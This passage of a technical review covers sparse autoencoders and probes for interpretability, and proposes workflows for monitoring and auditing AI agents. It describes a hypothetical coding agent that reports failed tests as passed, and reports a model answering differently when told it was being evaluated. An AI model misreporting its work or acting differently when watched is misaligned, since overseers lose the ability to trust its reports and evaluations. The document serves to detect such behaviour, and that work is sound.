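Researchers have combined labels and dictionaries in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to unsupervised training.

| Method | What the labels decide | What training finds without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised SAE | Which concepts exist and which examples contain them | No new concepts; only the numbers that represent the given ones |
| Probe on a few SAE features | Which features to use and how to weight them | All the candidate features |
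| Concept selection guided by a teacher | What the teacher predicts, and so which features to keep | All the candidate features |

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a supervised dictionary for one small task. In the task, GPT-2 Small reads that two people went somewhere and one of them gave something away, and it has to name the other as the recipient. The labels were the two names and their order. Editing the supervised features gave excellent control over the model's answer. SAEs also learned interpretable features for the task, but editing them gave less control, even when the SAEs were trained only on such sentences.

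El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, fix the list of concepts in advance. Their loss is

‖X − W·σ(Y)‖

X holds the numbers that represent each training text. Y gives every concept a block of ten numbers, which are zero in texts without the concept and identical in all texts with it. Training adjusts these blocks and the decoder W. The training texts were about 1,500 prompts for an image generator, which left out some combinations, such as a blond character with blue eyes in certain settings. Replacing the block for brown hair with the one for blond changed the hair correctly in all of the more than 50 images inspected, although other details sometimes changed too. This is evidence that the method can control an easy attribute. The paper doesn't report how accurately the method detects concepts,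 so we don't know whether it does better or worse than a probe.

A fully supervised dictionary has no feature for a concept missing from the list. *AnyBottle*, a 2026 paper on concept selection, mentions a compromise in which researchers tie some of an SAE's features to named concepts and leave the others free.

A probe on a few SAE features keeps discovery separate from keying. As the earlier comparisons showed, it is usually a little less accurate than an ordinary probe on familiar cases, and the gap is larger on unfamiliar ones. One reason may be that researchers who rank features one at a time can end up choosing several that carry the same information.

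Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, choose features in a way that avoids this. They first train an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on the labelled examples. They then build up a small set of SAE features that reproduces the teacher's outputs. At each round they calculate the part of those outputs that the current set can't explain, the residual R, and score every candidate feature j by

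‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists the feature's activation on each example. They add the feature with the highest score. To shorten the search, they consider only features that are active on parts of the input that influence the teacher but not yet the smaller classifier.

Suppose features A and B each correlate with the teacher's output at 0.5 and with each other at 0.9, while C correlates with the output at 0.3 and not at all with A or B. Keying one feature at a time would pick A and B. But once A is in the set, B's covariance with the residual is only 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.05, while C's is still 0.3. This method therefore picks A and C instead.

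About 94 selected features classified news by topic with 90.4% accuracy. A probe on the SAE's 31,477 active features did no better, and the teacher did 0.2 points better. For sentences from medical abstracts, 100 features matched the teacher at 76.0%, about 2.5 points better than the probe on the full dictionary. So a team can use a much shorter list of features with very little loss of accuracy, though someone still has to read about a hundred descriptions. Both tasks are very different from detecting deception, and the result depends on the teacher. When the teacher was a language model that had not been trained for the news task, the selected features reached only 70.5%, while a probe fitted to the labels reached 88.3%. Stammer and colleagues also point out that a teacher that relies on a shortcut will pass it on.

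### Using a dictionary only for discovery

All of these methods begin with a known property. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this is the wrong use for SAEs. Detection and steering start from an already named concept, and other methods do both well. Unlike a probe, an SAE can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of.

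Their evidence comes from three projects. In the first, some of the same researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or simply asking a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In the second, an SAE-based method compared two sizes of an open language model and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". In the third, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, and experiments on the features confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

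Peng and colleagues add that discovery can work even with unreliable features, because researchers can check a suggestion about headlines against the headlines themselves and drop it if it is wrong. In a monitor, however, an unreliable feature directly causes missed cases.

But such checks can only expose false suggestions, not concepts that the dictionary has missed. This is the most serious objection to relying on SAEs in a safety audit, where a missed behaviour may be the main danger. Makelov and colleagues found that an SAE can learn the stronger of two relevant concepts and consistently miss one that is only slightly weaker. A rare feature may also appear under one random seed and not another. People can create gaps too. Goodfire released a widely used SAE with 65,536 features, but descriptions exist for only 61,521, perhaps because the company removed many features related to harm.

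The line between known and unknown is also less sharp than the proposal suggests. The concepts in the headline project were unknown, but the researchers keyed their choice of features to a known criterion, reader engagement. An audit for unexpected behaviour is harder because it has no such criterion.

### A phrase in the training data

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a search without a criterion. They examined 10,000 of the prompts and responses used to train Tulu 3, an open language model. They had a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, read this text, and used the Goodfire SAE to record which features were active. They then looked for features in the prompts that tended to occur with features in the responses, as measured by normalised pointwise mutual information:

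ln[p(i,j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−ln p(i,j))

Here p(i) and p(j) are the shares of examples with each feature, and p(i,j) is the share with both. The measure is 0 when the features are independent and 1 when they always occur together. If 20% of prompts contained mathematics, 10% of responses expressed hope and 8% of examples had both, the measure would be 0.55.

Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were associated with a feature for hope in the responses, because many responses to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Nobody had labelled this pattern, although it came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the responses. Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, while a comparable Llama model never used it. Tulu 3 was most likely to use it when a problem had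 several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it even for coding problems.

A language model asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one, but a simpler baseline would very likely have found the sentence. A program that counts every five-word phrase, and compares responses to maths prompts with the rest, should rank such a frequent fixed sentence near the top. It would not have found the triggers, such as several parts or a character, because these have no fixed wording. The dictionary was therefore more useful for finding the triggers than for finding the sentence.

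In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated and compared its answers to coding problems with its usual ones. The SAE search found that structured reasoning rose by 19 percentage points and formal definitions by 18. Neither is a fixed phrase, so counting phrases would have been less likely to find them. The SAE searches used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as the language-model baselines. But these searches only analyse a model's text, so they can't find a state that leaves no trace there.

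### Monitoring a known behaviour

Suppose the company with the coding agent knows that the agent sometimes reports failed tests as passed. The company has a clear criterion and can obtain many cases, so it should use a probe keyed to labelled reports. It should use the dictionary to look for flaws in the labelled data.

| Step | Validation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Label reports by comparing them with the logged test results | Rerun the tests for a sample of reports that have no log, and label those too | The probe detects false reports that contradict a log but misses the others |
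| Fit a difference of means and a logistic regression | Leave out whole kinds of project, and compare the probe with a monitor that reads only the text | Accuracy drops on the projects left out, or the text monitor does just as well |
| List the dictionary features that differ most between true and false reports | Collect true reports with each suspicious feature and false reports without it | The score follows the feature instead of the false report |
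| Set a threshold | Measure false alarms on honest reports from ordinary use | Reviewers get more alarms than they can check, or most come from one harmless activity |
| Put the probe into use | Rerun the tests for a random sample of reports, especially after each model update | The average score falls, but the sample contains as many false reports as before |

The threshold depends on the reviewers' time. If the agent writes 50,000 reports a week and reviewers can look into about 100 false alarms, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 0.2%. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 1,500 independent honest reports with no alarms.

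If someone had to justify each alarm, the company could restrict the probe to a small set of selected features. It has little reason to do so here, because a reviewer can check whether the report was true by rerunning the tests.

### Searching a new model for surprises

Now suppose the company has trained a new version of the agent and wants to know whether it does anything unexpected. The company has no labels, so it can't key a probe. It should use a dictionary together with searches that take fewer resources, because each method misses different things.

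| Step | Validation | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give the old and new versions the same tasks, and compare their outputs with an SAE, phrase counts and a language model | Train copies of the new version to have odd habits, and have people who don't know the habits search for them | The search misses the planted habits, or phrase counts find everything the SAE finds |
| Compare the activations of the two versions, using neurons and several dictionaries trained with different seeds | Check that a difference recurs across seeds and that each feature still responds to the same kind of text | The difference appears in only one dictionary, or the feature has changed its meaning |
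| Choose the largest differences using half of the tasks | Test only those differences on the other half | Most of them disappear |
| Describe each remaining difference as a behaviour with a trigger | Write new prompts with and without the trigger | The behaviour is equally common in both |
| Collect labelled cases of any harmful behaviour and fit a probe | Test the probe on cases that the team found without using the feature | The probe detects only cases in which the feature is active |

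The planted habits are the best available answer to the objection about missed concepts, though a limited one. Even if the searchers found all ten planted habits, the search could still miss up to about 26% of similar habits, at 95% confidence. Real unexpected habits may also be subtler than any the company thinks to plant.

Dividing the tasks in half removes most of the false leads that come from comparing tens of thousands of features. If the team picks the 200 largest differences in the first half and tests each on the second half at a significance level of 0.00025 (0.05/200), it has at most a 5% chance of confirming any false leads.

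When a harmful behaviour is confirmed, the company can monitor it the same way as the false test reports. It should not collect its labelled cases only from transcripts in which the feature was active, because a probe trained on those would probably miss the same cases the feature misses. Reading a random sample of transcripts takes longer, but it can turn up those cases too.
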